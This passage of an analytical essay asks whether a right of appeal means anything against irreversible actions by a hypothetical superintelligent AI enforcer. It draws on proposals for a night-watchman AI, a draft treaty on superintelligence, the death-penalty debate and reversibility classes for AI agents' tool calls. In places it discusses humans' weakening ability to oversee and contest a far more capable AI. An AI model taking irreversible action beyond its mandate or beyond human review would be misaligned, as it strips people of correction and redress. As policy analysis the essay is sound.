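# Irreversible enforcement by an AI and the right to appeal

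## The AI enforcer and the argument that appeals against it are empty

An AI enforcer is an AI system with the power and mandate to make communities keep a short list of shared rules. Nobody has built one, but several writers on the future of AI have proposed one, usually for a period when AI systems are far more capable than any person or government. They usually limit its job to stopping wars, engineered plagues and the building of rival AIs.

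An AI enforcer will sometimes act against someone who broke no rule. Legal systems deal with such mistakes largely by letting people appeal, and appeals take time. Some of the enforcer's possible actions, such as demolishing a plant, wiping out a technology or moving a population, may be impossible to undo by the time anyone hears the appeal. One can therefore argue that a right to appeal such actions is empty. The logic is simple, so the argument's soundness depends almost entirely on whether its premises are true.

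### A few rules over many communities

The political setting is a *pluralist framework*, an order in which communities live by their own rules within a few limits that bind them all. The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in "A Framework for Utopia", the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick thinks people differ too much for any single kind of society to be best for all of them, and his long list of examples includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Yogi Berra. He concludes that utopia should be a framework for many utopias, which people join and leave as they choose, and none of which may impose its pattern on the others.

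Communities inside the libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the examples of a commune or kibbutz next door to a community with private property, and of a town that puts one form of worship at the centre of public life. In *The framework for utopia*, Ralf Bader reads Nozick as ruling out imperialistic behaviour, but not communities that would like to conquer their neighbours. On his reading, such communities may govern themselves by their own principles so long as they don't force those principles on anyone else.

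Nozick gives the job of enforcement to a central authority, whose main role is to keep some communities from invading others or seizing their people and assets. The same authority would protect each person's right to leave and judge conflicts that communities cannot settle peacefully, so one body would both enforce and judge. Nozick asks how anyone will ensure that the authority does only its proper job, but he puts the question aside because he has "nothing special to add" to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. The chapter leaves open what a community can do once the authority has acted against it by mistake, though an earlier part of the book does have a theory of compensation.

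### Why give the job to an AI

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Eric Neyman, 2025) proposes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI much more capable than humans, keep the peace. The leading powers, for instance the United States and China, would agree in advance on a list of its duties and check that the developers trained it on that list. The name and the narrow mandate come from Nozick's minimal state, which does little more than protect people from violence and theft. Neyman expects the arrival of the first ASI to be dangerous even if its makers have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals they intend. Small groups might be able to make bioweapons, and a state that is losing the race to build ASI might start a nuclear war rather than let a rival win.

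The attraction of an AI here is partly sheer strength and partly trust. A reader replying to Neyman suggests that an AI might carry out its mandate impartially, without using its surveillance powers for anything else, which is hard to promise on behalf of a human police force. (The same reader points out that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when such judges were available.)

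Neyman expects the night watchman's strength to go mostly unused. If Russia prepares to invade Poland, the night watchman tells Russia that the invasion will fail. If Russia invades anyway, the night watchman destroys its weapons without injuring anyone. This is gentle by the standards of war, but Russia still loses the weapons.

Neyman sketches how disputes could be settled. Where the rules are ambiguous, a group of humans, AIs or humans with AI help could decide what the night watchman should do, much as American courts interpret statutes. Alternatively, the ASI could simulate a panel of people and follow what they would agree on. The powers could also divide the night watchman into several systems, with one deciding on an action, another checking that it is within the mandate, and another carrying it out. The major powers could amend the night watchman's duties or retire it by consensus.

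All of this helps with disputes about what the rules *mean*, but does much less for disputes about what happened. Suppose everyone agrees that nobody may build a bioweapon, and the night watchman wrongly believes that a laboratory is building one. The panel has no ambiguity in the rule to resolve. The verifying system might catch the error if it checks the evidence as well as the mandate, but Neyman describes it as checking the mandate. Once the laboratory is gone, its owners have no procedure they can start, and nobody owes them anything. Solving alignment doesn't remove the difficulty, because a system with exactly the right goals can still be wrong about the facts.

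Neyman spent a week working out the proposal at Forethought, a research group that has since published a version for the settlement of space, *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). In this version, every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent nightwatchman, which stays more powerful than anyone in the colony the probe founds. It enforces a short universal code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical amounts of suffering. Beyond that, colonists govern themselves.

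Forethought adds a reason for acting early. On Earth a government can usually wait for a crime and then punish it, and the prospect of punishment deters others. This approach fails between galaxies, because neighbours might need millions of years just to learn that an aggressor had conquered someone. It fails at any distance for the worst offences. If a reckless colony could trigger a physical process that destroys everything in its path at the speed of light (physicists don't know whether this is possible), nobody would be left to punish it. The nightwatchman therefore has to stop violations before they occur.

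Forethought also wants enforcement to be "unchallengeable" and perfectly reliable. "Unchallengeable" seems to mean that no colonist could overpower the nightwatchman. That would not in itself stop colonists from contesting its decisions before a judge, but the proposal includes no judge. A footnote explains that perfect reliability means the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one.

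An enforcer can fail by missing a real violation or by acting against someone innocent. The passage is about enforcing the code with certainty, so "failure" there seems to mean mainly missed violations. But unless its evidence is perfect, an enforcer that must never miss a world-destroying experiment has to act on weak suspicion, and the weaker the suspicion, the more innocent laboratories it will close.

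Forethought does take error seriously in other ways. If every nightwatchman shared one bug, it would affect every colony at once. Building them to different designs reduces that risk but raises the chance that at least one design is flawed. Legitimate authorities could send updates, for example after a vote to add a prohibition. Surveillance could be lax for minor rules, such as galactic taxes, and strict for rules whose violation would be catastrophic. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. These safeguards apply to the design and the rules. An update can change what the nightwatchman does next, but the proposal offers no hearing or redress to a colony that has already lost something by mistake.

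### A treaty with states as the enforcers

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, is a fair test of whether these gaps come from the speculative setting and would be filled in actual legal text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the development of superintelligence. The enforcers are states rather than an AI, but they face the same problem, because if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, punishing a country after it has built one would be too late.

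Article XII of the draft covers "Protective Actions". A state with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, may sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize clusters of AI chips, or use military force to disable or destroy the hardware. These actions are a last resort, and except in emergencies, milder steps such as sanctions come first. The state must keep its action necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians where practical, and publish a statement of what it is targeting and when it will stop. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Both destroyed equipment, so the drafters clearly have irreversible action in mind.

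The draft does provide for review by an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, which examines whether each Protective Action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. States can also complain before any action is taken. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days, and if that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can take it to the Council. Scher and colleagues chose these short deadlines in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before they strike. But they add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, so the draft also provides for review afterwards.

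Articles XI and XII contain no duty to rebuild, replace or pay for what a strike destroyed, even if the party was wrongly hit. If the review leads the Council to find a violation, it can act against the violator by requiring extra monitoring or limits on its AI work, making it give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending Protective Actions. The list is open-ended (the Council's actions "may include" these), but the stated purposes are to prevent dangerous AI activities and to reprimand, and paying a victim fits neither very well.

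Later texts don't add a remedy for the party hit. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the review of cyber and military actions but mentions none. The version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference refers readers to the same appendices for the treaty's wording. A web version of *Article XII* has the Council report its findings to a conference of all the parties, which makes the findings more public but still provides no remedy.

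Article XII allows action against non-parties and against non-state actors such as companies, but only a party to the treaty may raise a concern under Article XI. If a missile destroyed a company's data centre, the company would need a member state to take up its case. The Council also works by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI, so a finding against an American or Chinese strike would apparently need the vote of the country that launched it.

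Article XII also leaves a subtler gap, because it permits action on *credible evidence*, which can still mislead. A state might strike on good grounds, hit the building it aimed at, use no more force than the supposed threat called for, and learn the next day that the building held only weather models. If the Council judges whether the strike was "necessary" by what the attacker knew, it could approve the strike. The owners would then have lost their building to an action that nobody will call wrong, and the other parties have promised not to answer an approved strike with reprisals or sanctions.

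### Enforcement, adjudication, appeal, relief and stay

*Enforcement* is making someone comply with a rule, by force if necessary. *Adjudication* is deciding a dispute about what the rule requires or what the facts are. In an ordinary criminal case, adjudication comes first, and the state imprisons someone only after a court has convicted them. An enforcer whose task is prevention often has to enforce first and leave adjudication until afterward.

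An *appeal* is a challenge to an enforcement action before a *tribunal*, a body separate from the enforcer that can review what the enforcer did. (Lawyers often use the word only for challenges to a lower court's judgment, but here it covers any challenge to the enforcer's action.) The *appellant* is the person or community that brings the appeal. *Relief* is anything the tribunal can order that changes the appellant's position, such as an order to stop or to give something back. A *stay* suspends the action until the tribunal has decided the appeal, which preserves the thing in dispute without settling who is right.

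### Three cases

In the first case, a self-governing community runs a biological plant. The AI enforcer concludes that the plant is making a banned pathogen and destroys the plant. The community says that the plant made vaccines.

In the second case, the enforcer removes a technology that a community depends on. It decides that the technology breaks a shared rule, so it dismantles the machines and erases every copy of the designs. After a few years without practice, the people who knew how to use the technology have forgotten much of what they knew.

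In the third case, the enforcer relocates the people of a valley because it judges that their presence there breaches a shared rule. It might believe, for example, that they took the land from a neighbouring community. Unlike the plant, the valley still exists afterwards, so its people could in principle go back, but it is less clear whether they could regain the life they had.

Suppose the plant is worth 100 units to the community and a release of the pathogen would do 2,000 units of harm. The enforcer puts the probability that the plant is making the pathogen at 0.9. Suppose also that the enforcer's probabilities are well calibrated, so nine of every ten plants it suspects this strongly are making the pathogen. The tribunal needs 30 days to decide an appeal, and it always judges correctly.

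Assuming a tribunal that never errs is generous. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests the idea of a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate against six requirements from political theory and AI safety research. The paper finds structural failures on four, including the requirement that the governed can effectively contest what the authority does. Rost argues that checks that work separately on human institutions begin to fail together here, because they all depend on people's capacity to oversee a system far more capable than they are. A real tribunal might have little evidence except what the enforcer itself had gathered. But assuming a perfect tribunal is useful because it isolates the problem of time. If an appeal is worthless even before a perfect tribunal, improving the tribunal won't solve the problem.

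An enforcer would be reluctant to wait because waiting can have the higher expected loss even when a release is unlikely. The enforcer can destroy the plant today, or let it run for 30 days and destroy it only if the tribunal finds it guilty. A guilty plant is destroyed under both options, so its value doesn't affect the comparison. The plant is innocent with probability 0.1, so destroying it today has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. Waiting loses 2,000 units if the plant is guilty *and* a release happens during the 30 days. If the chance of a release from a guilty plant in that time is *r*, the expected loss from waiting is 0.9 × *r* × 2,000 = 1,800*r*. The two losses are equal when *r* is 10/1,800, or about 0.56 percent. At a release risk of 1 percent, the expected loss is 18 units from waiting and 10 units from destroying the plant today.

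So an ordinary risk of release is enough to make destroying the plant first the better choice, even with a flawless tribunal only a month away. This calculation compares only two options, and an enforcer that could seal the plant for 30 days would need a different one. It also counts a loss to the plant's owners as interchangeable with a loss to everyone else, which the owners may not accept, since they bear the whole loss in the one case in ten where the enforcer is mistaken.

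### The argument

The argument that their right of appeal is empty runs as follows.

1. Some enforcement actions are irreversible: afterwards nobody can restore the earlier state at an acceptable cost.
2. The AI enforcer will take these actions before the tribunal decides an appeal.
3. A tribunal that decides the appeal afterwards can give the appellant nothing.
4. A right of appeal that can give the appellant nothing is worthless.

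Therefore, against irreversible enforcement actions, the right of appeal is worthless.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to appeals against actions that no one can reverse. It also doesn't imply that the enforcer acted badly. In the plant case, destroying first may be the right policy, and the argument would still apply to the innocent owners, who would win their appeal.

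The argument doesn't appear in this form in any of the proposals, but they make its first two premises seem plausible. Neyman's night watchman destroys weapons, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted allows the destruction of chips. Forethought gives the clearest reason to expect action before judgment. But premise 2 is that the enforcer will always act first, and the proposals support only the weaker claim that it will sometimes have to. An army massing on a border gives warning, and Neyman's night watchman uses that time to talk. If some irreversible actions can wait 30 days and others can't, the conclusion holds only for the ones that can't.

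Premise 3 has some support from the draft treaty, where the review itself offers a wrongly hit party nothing, but the drafters could have written it differently. A tribunal that cannot bring back a plant worth 100 units might still order someone to pay 100 units. Money changes the appellant's position, so it counts as relief by the definition above. A defender of the premise has to say either that nobody will be both able and obliged to pay, or that payment doesn't make up for the loss. The second reply seems more plausible for the valley than for the plant.

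Premise 4 bases the value of the right to appeal on what the appellant gets, but the two could differ. Suppose the tribunal finds, 30 days too late, that the plant made vaccines and that the enforcer had misread a shipping record. The owners would not get their plant back. But a community with similar shipping records and a similar plant that is still standing would learn of an error it badly needs to know about, and so would whoever can correct the enforcer.

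## What makes an enforcement action irreversible

Whether an enforcement action is irreversible depends on what "irreversible" means. On one reading, every action is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs only one way, so someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. By that standard, sealing a plant for a month is as irreversible as blowing it up, and premise 1 is true but useless. On another reading, money can reverse a loss, so almost nothing is irreversible if someone pays enough.

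Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) studied 91 articles in which one of the two concepts played a substantive role, and about three-quarters gave no definition. Some articles used "irreversible" for changes that nothing can reverse, such as extinction. Others used it for changes that nothing would reverse on a time scale that matters to people. For example, a glacier may return in ten thousand years, but that is too late for the people who drink its meltwater.

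The word "irreversible" can also express a judgment. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. Premise 1 uses the term evaluatively, because it concerns states that nobody can restore at an *acceptable* cost, and someone has to decide what is acceptable.

### Four reasons a loss may last

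A ruling for the appellant may not fully undo an enforcement action. Restoring the earlier state may be *physically impossible*, as when a person has died or the only copy of a text has burned. It may be possible, but only at a *prohibitive cost*. It may be possible and affordable, but nobody with the authority to do it is willing (*refusal*). Even if someone restores the object completely, the appellant will have gone without it in the meantime (*lost time*).

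An enforcement action is still reversible if the enforcer could undo it but refuses. If the enforcer could rebuild the plant but won't, a tribunal with power over the enforcer could order the rebuilding. Counting refusal as irreversibility under premise 1 would assume that tribunals can't accomplish anything, which is what premise 3 is supposed to show.

Premise 1 can't refer to lost time either, since even the mildest measure causes some. But lost time can lead to worse harm. If sealing a plant stops vaccine production for a month and a child dies of a disease the vaccine would have prevented, lifting the seal won't undo the death.

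That leaves physical impossibility and prohibitive cost. Sunstein suspects that reversibility is a continuum, and that the useful question is how much reversal would cost. People can restore even a lost forest, at a price. But whether a price is prohibitive depends on who pays it. Suppose the plant is worth 100 units to its community and would cost 150 to rebuild. The community won't rebuild it. An AI enforcer of the kind in the proposals, stronger than any government, might easily afford the 150, and might know how to rebuild the plant for 20. The more capable the enforcer, the fewer of its actions are irreversible because of cost alone.

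Buhr and colleagues observe that "irreversible" can mean the people involved have decided a change is too costly to reverse. This gives some power to whoever applies the word. An enforcer that judged the cost of its own repairs could make many of its mistakes irreversible by refusing to pay to fix them.

### Execution, imprisonment and control over one's life

Opponents of the death penalty often argue that courts make mistakes and that nobody can correct an execution. In "Is the Death Penalty Irrevocable?" (1984), the philosopher Michael Davis replied that execution and imprisonment differ less than this argument requires. In *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment*, Yost (2011) strengthens Davis's case and then argues that it fails.

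Davis separates two senses of "revocable". A punishment is *absolutely* revocable if the state can return the person to exactly the condition they were in before. Execution fails this test, and so does a month in prison, because nobody can give back the month. A punishment is *substantially* revocable if the state can make up for it. Davis counts the state as having done so either if it does everything in its power and this is far from negligible, or if it does enough that the wronged person would say it had been worth it. Yost thinks most people would accept two wrongful days in jail for $100,000 and a public announcement of their innocence, whereas a bag of nickels after twenty years in jail would be an insult.

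Davis then claims that the state can compensate the dead, because people have interests that outlive them, which is why they buy life insurance. In Yost's example, a father with an incurable disease has devoted himself to giving his daughter a better life. The state wrongly executes him, discovers the mistake, clears his name everywhere and pays the daughter a million dollars. Perhaps the father would have agreed to this exchange if asked beforehand.

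The obvious objection is that a dead man can't receive anything. Defenders of the view reply that the payment benefits the father as he was when alive, because it makes it true that his hopes for his daughter would succeed. Critics respond that nothing benefits a person without changing their body or mind. Yost considers the dispute open and doesn't need to settle it.

Yost's own objection is that revoking a punishment involves more than compensating for it. A state that paid a wrongly convicted prisoner handsomely but kept them locked up would not have revoked the punishment. It must also stop the unjust treatment, correct the person's legal status, and return control over their life, meaning the ability to direct their own actions toward their own aims. The state can still correct a person's legal status after they die, but it can't return control to them. Yost also sees this as a matter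 of legitimacy, because protecting people's control over their lives is much of what justifies legal coercion.

Yost's distinction seems to survive this dispute. Absolute revocability puts every serious punishment in the same category. Davis's first standard for substantial revocability measures the state's effort, so a poor state could "revoke" a punishment while leaving its victim mostly uncompensated. Punishments do differ in whether the person can be given back control of their life, but this difference doesn't exactly separate execution from imprisonment. Yost accepts that long solitary confinement with torture can destroy a person's ability to run their own life, and he would count that as irrevocable too.

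Yost's argument doesn't refute Davis's further point that much of the practical difference between execution and imprisonment lies in how long anyone has to find an error and cancel the rest of the sentence. If the error in a twenty-year sentence comes to light after five years, the court can still cancel fifteen. Davis therefore suggests a more modest argument against execution, that fallible people should, other things equal, avoid penalties that make correction less likely. This argument also applies to an AI enforcer, which is fallible too, and it doesn't require proof that a loss is irreversible in every sense.

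### Undoing what an AI agent has done

With software, a researcher can take an action, undo it, and check exactly what came back. Waghmare and Sufi did this in *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), as part of a scheme for deciding when an AI agent may act without asking. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, for instance to edit files or send messages. The scheme sorts tool calls into five classes. Zhai, Li and Wang had proposed four classes in *Revisable by Design* (April 2026), to help an agent cope when its user changes the instructions halfway through a task.

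| Class in Waghmare and Sufi | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changed | Act | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Compensable |
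| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time | No exact match |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or compensates for it | Never act alone | Irreversible |

Both schemes distinguish compensable actions from irreversible ones, whereas premise 1 concerns only whether anyone can restore the earlier state. If the plant's owners would accept 100 units as an equivalent, Zhai and colleagues would presumably call its demolition compensable. Waghmare and Sufi would put it in R3 or higher, because R3 includes changes to the physical state of things. R3 also covers cases where recovery depends on another person, who might refuse. Zhai and colleagues have no such class, and they count an action as irreversible if compensation is either impossible or prohibitively expensive.

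Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent must already be able to restore that state on its own. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of everything the agent did may meet only the first requirement.

They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers and put 115 of the 203 tools that change anything in R4. They wrote these draft labels with AI assistance, and the check on them was weak. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Some differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would notice the change, so even a written definition left room for disagreement about what can be undone.

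In the first experiment, an agent edited a text file and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the edit: restoring a saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and comparing the versions and merging them. They tested each method in four situations with four variants of the file, for 48 trials in all. When nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, every method brought back the original. When a colleague had since edited a different paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four variants, the conditional restore made no change, and the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, restoring the copy again erased the later work, and the other two methods left the file unchanged. In the last situation there was no saved copy, so the system did not make the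 edit.

A second set of experiments covered six tools for databases and for Git, a system that records versions of a project, in 16 scenarios with two sample texts each. A complete repeat gave the same results. In one scenario, the agent created a database table, another person added a row, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent's action, but it also deleted the other person's row. In a Git scenario, a contributor had saved a new version on top of the agent's. The usual undo command removed the contributor's version from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on disk.

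Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undoing goes wrong in practice. The files were artificial, and people's changes came one after another. But one clear case is enough to show that perfectly restoring the old state can destroy something valuable.

Zhai and colleagues tested how much an agent has to undo. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks such as planning an event, the user's new instructions contradicted a compensable step that the agent had already taken. Going back only to the earliest conflicting step scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run. Undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17, a negligible difference, but discarded 11.41 steps. An agent can therefore undo its work selectively, at least when the conflicting steps are easy to identify. The researchers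 had labelled every simulated tool with its class beforehand, so the runs couldn't test whether an action that looked reversible really was.

### How reversibility fades

Zhai and colleagues define an action *a* as reversible if some inverse action, done immediately after *a*, returns the world to its earlier state. For example, an agent can undo creating a file by deleting it. The definition doesn't cover anything that happens between the action and its reversal. Suppose someone else does *b* after the agent does *a*. Restoring a saved copy still brings back the state before *a*, but it also erases *b*, whatever *b* was, and so harms the person who did it.

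Physical enforcement has the same problem. Suppose that the day after the enforcer clears the valley, returning its people would cost 50 units, and any cost up to 100 is acceptable. New families then move in, one a day, and each adds 2 units to the cost because someone will have to move them out again and find them homes. After 25 days the cost reaches 100. The relocation was reversible when the enforcer carried it out, but the tribunal rules on day 30, five days too late. If the enforcer had kept the valley empty, the cost might have stayed near 50.

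How long an appeal takes matters only relative to how fast others build on the situation the enforcement action creates. A 30-day appeal is slow when a valley fills up in a month, but quick when a site stays empty for years.

Officials can also become less willing to reverse course. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about an American law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they decide on a project. Breyer argued that a late study may make no difference, because administrators are less likely to tear down a project that is nearly finished than one they have just begun. He attributed this partly to psychology. In the terms above, this unwillingness is refusal, and a tribunal might overcome it with a firm order, if it is willing to give one.

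### The plant, the technology and the valley

The plant's buildings and equipment are the easiest to restore. If the community has kept its plans, a builder can follow them, given money and permission. The enforcer's mandate may not include rebuilding, but whoever wrote the mandate chose that limit. The weeks without vaccine cannot be recovered. A cell line that existed only in the plant's freezers would be a physical loss, which the enforcer could have avoided by taking a sample first.

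Demolition can also destroy the evidence. If the only proof that the plant made vaccines was in its tanks, a real tribunal may never learn that the enforcer was wrong. Assuming that the tribunal always judges correctly hides this loss. In Yost's terms, though, the plant's owners are much closer to a wrongly imprisoned person than to an executed one, because they are still there and run their own affairs.

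The technology consists of objects, records and skills, which can replace one another to some extent. Engineers with the designs can rebuild the machines. If the designs are gone, people who remember how the machines worked can redraw many of them, and if those people have forgotten, good records can help retrain them. The danger comes when both the records and the skills are gone. The skills will be nearly intact if a ruling comes 30 days after the erasure, but after ten years there may be nobody left who has them.

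Nuclear disarmament is a useful comparison because it aims to make removal permanent. VCDNP's *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025) describes irreversible disarmament as harder when it must be complete than when it covers a limited number of delivery systems. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that irreversible disarmament means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and letting tacit knowledge (know-how that people never wrote down) erode. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* questions whether permanence is possible, because people who built a weapon from scratch could build it again, and more easily now that everyone knows it works.

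This suggests that wiping out a technology is harder than it appears in the second case. But the basics of nuclear weapons are widely known, whereas a small community's technology may have left no trace outside the community. If the enforcer leaves the knowledge intact, a guilty community can start again, but the more thoroughly it removes the knowledge, the less an innocent community can recover.

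The valley is the hardest case to classify. Its people could go back, but they have missed a harvest, some of the old have died, and after enough years many of the young will have grown up elsewhere. Some of them may not want to go back, and forcing them would be a second relocation. Under Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility, which fits here, some losses are irreversible because what is gone is unique and has no real substitute. Such things don't have infinite value, and people do trade them against money, but an equivalent valley elsewhere would not replace this one. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never be able to tell whether a remedy is enough, and a tribunal would be an outsider.

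Here the result of Yost's test depends on how the enforcer moved people. If they went together and kept their assembly and schools, they can still decide as a community whether to return. If the enforcer scattered them across twenty cities, each person may have regained control over their own life, but the community can no longer decide anything. Scattering them is the closest any of the three cases comes to an execution, and premise 1 is strongest there.

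### Waiting can be irreversible too

An enforcer should not always avoid the irreversible option, because doing nothing can also be irreversible. Sunstein writes that environmental policy often involves "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting fossil fuel use may prevent lasting damage to the climate, but it may also lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks. American courts have faced the same problem on a smaller scale. An order against a logging road would normally protect a forest, but judges have made an exception where the order would keep loggers from removing diseased trees and so let the infection spread.

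Deaths from an escaped pathogen would be permanent, whereas a demolished plant could be replaced. A rule to avoid whatever is hardest to reverse would therefore favour destroying the plant, unless the enforcer had a gentler way to stop a release. The classes for AI agents don't capture this because they apply to actions, so an agent that makes no tool call gets no class, even if its inaction lets something terrible happen.

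In the valley, delay can harm either side. If its people did take the land from a neighbouring community, every year the enforcer waits gives them more time to build houses and raise children there, which reduces the neighbours' chance of returning.

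## Enforcing with measures that can be undone

An AI enforcer that suspects a plant can lock it instead of destroying it. If the lock holds for 30 days, the enforcer doesn't need to demolish anything before the tribunal rules, and owners who win their appeal get their plant back. The plant calculation left out this option, so it seemed to support premise 2 of the argument, that the enforcer will take irreversible actions before the tribunal decides. It compared destroying the plant with letting it run for 30 days, and at a release risk of 1 percent, destroying it had the lower expected loss.

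### The least irreversible measure

This suggests that the enforcer should use the least irreversible measure that can contain the danger until the tribunal decides the appeal, and should give reasons if no reversible measure can.

Every measure carries some risk, since even a demolition crew might spill something, so whoever writes the mandate has to set a limit, *L*, on the chance that the harm occurs before the ruling. A measure "holds the danger" if it stays within that limit. The "least irreversible" measure is the one with the smallest total loss if it is undone, counting both the expense of restoring the earlier state and what the appellant loses in the meantime. If measure *m* has a chance *s*(*m*) of failing to prevent the harm and a total loss *C*(*m*), the enforcer picks the measure with the lowest *C*(*m*) among those with *s*(*m*) ≤ *L*.

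The reasons are useful only if the enforcer lists the measures it considered and explains why each would have failed, much as Indian officials must now explain why demolishing a building is the only option. A tribunal can check such an explanation even after the plant is gone. For example, whether a lock would have held for 30 days depends partly on facts about locks that the tribunal can still examine.

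The measure that is easiest to undo may not be the mildest. Moving a family into a hotel for a week is harsher than erasing a single file, but the move is mostly reversible and the erasure may be permanent. The draft treaty on superintelligence puts milder steps before military force, but an enforcer could follow that order and still do something permanent early on.

### Options for the plant, the technology and the valley

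The gentlest option for the plant is to guard it. Inspectors stand at the gate and check what leaves while production continues. This stops shipments but not leaks. The next step is to seal the plant by stopping work and closing the doors and valves with tags that break if anyone opens them. The enforcer could also disable the plant by removing a part it can't run without and storing that part, or take apart only the suspect production line and label the pieces.

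Before doing anything more drastic, the enforcer should take samples from the tanks and freezers to preserve the evidence and keep something to restart from. Waghmare and Sufi set a similar requirement for software agents. An agent may treat an edit as restorable from a saved copy only after confirming that the copy was saved. If saving fails, the edit returns to its stricter class.

To stop a technology, the enforcer can switch off the machines and put the designs in custody instead of erasing them. Custody doesn't preserve the engineers' skills, so they also need some way to keep practising, perhaps under supervision on a harmless part of the technology.

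The enforcer may not need to evacuate the valley. If its people took the land from a neighbouring community, the wrong is serious, but another 30 days of it probably adds little harm. The enforcer could ban new building and new arrivals and leave everyone where they are. Moving people before a ruling makes sense only if staying is dangerous, for instance if the valley sits on a leaking store of poison.

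In that case the evacuees should have a right to return by a set date, with the money for it set aside. The enforcer fixes the date before anyone leaves and deposits the cost of the return (50 units in the earlier example) with someone else, so it can't later decide the return is too expensive. The enforcer keeps the valley empty and houses the community together. If the date passes without a ruling, the people may go home unless the enforcer can show that the danger remains.

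### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists explained why a reversible measure can be worth paying for. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing natural land. Claude Henry published a closely related analysis of the "irreversibility effect" the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version of the model.

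An owner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent. Nobody knows at the start what the second period's benefits will be, but everyone learns this when the second period begins. Call the unknown factor θ, and let B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) be the second-period benefits with and without development. An owner who leaves the land alone at first can expect

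E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

in the second period, because they will see θ and then choose whichever is better. An analyst who replaces the unknown benefits with their averages, and settles the second-period choice in advance, expects only

max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The first quantity minus the second is the *option value* of not developing yet. It is never negative, because picking the better alternative for each outcome does at least as well, on average, as picking one alternative for all of them. The result doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

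In the plant case, demolition corresponds to development. After 30 days, the enforcer can reopen the plant or demolish it. Reopening an innocent plant is worth 100 units. Suppose that reopening a guilty one leads to a release and loses 2,000, and that demolition counts as 0. With a ruling, the enforcer reopens an innocent plant and demolishes a guilty one, for an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. Without a ruling, reopening has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 2,000 = −1,790, so the enforcer demolishes the plant and gets 0. The option value is therefore 10 units, which equals the expected wrongful loss from destroying the plant today.

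All of this value comes from the ruling. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. The OECD's account of the concept also requires an opportunity to learn, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. If an enforcer seals a plant for 30 days with no tribunal and no further investigation, it learns nothing and has paid to seal a plant it will demolish anyway. The owners need the seal for their appeal to be worth anything, but sealing the plant achieves little if they cannot appeal.

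In Arrow and Fisher's original setting, information arrives over time whether or not the owner develops the land, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That assumption fails for the plant. Demolishing it may destroy the proof that it made vaccines, which strengthens the case for preserving it. But taking apart one production line might be the quickest way to find out what the line produced, so a small irreversible step may sometimes be worth taking for what it reveals.

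### Sealing the plant

Suppose sealing costs 5 units, mostly in lost production, and leaves a 0.1 percent chance that a guilty plant releases the pathogen within the 30 days. As before, the enforcer puts the probability of guilt at 0.9.

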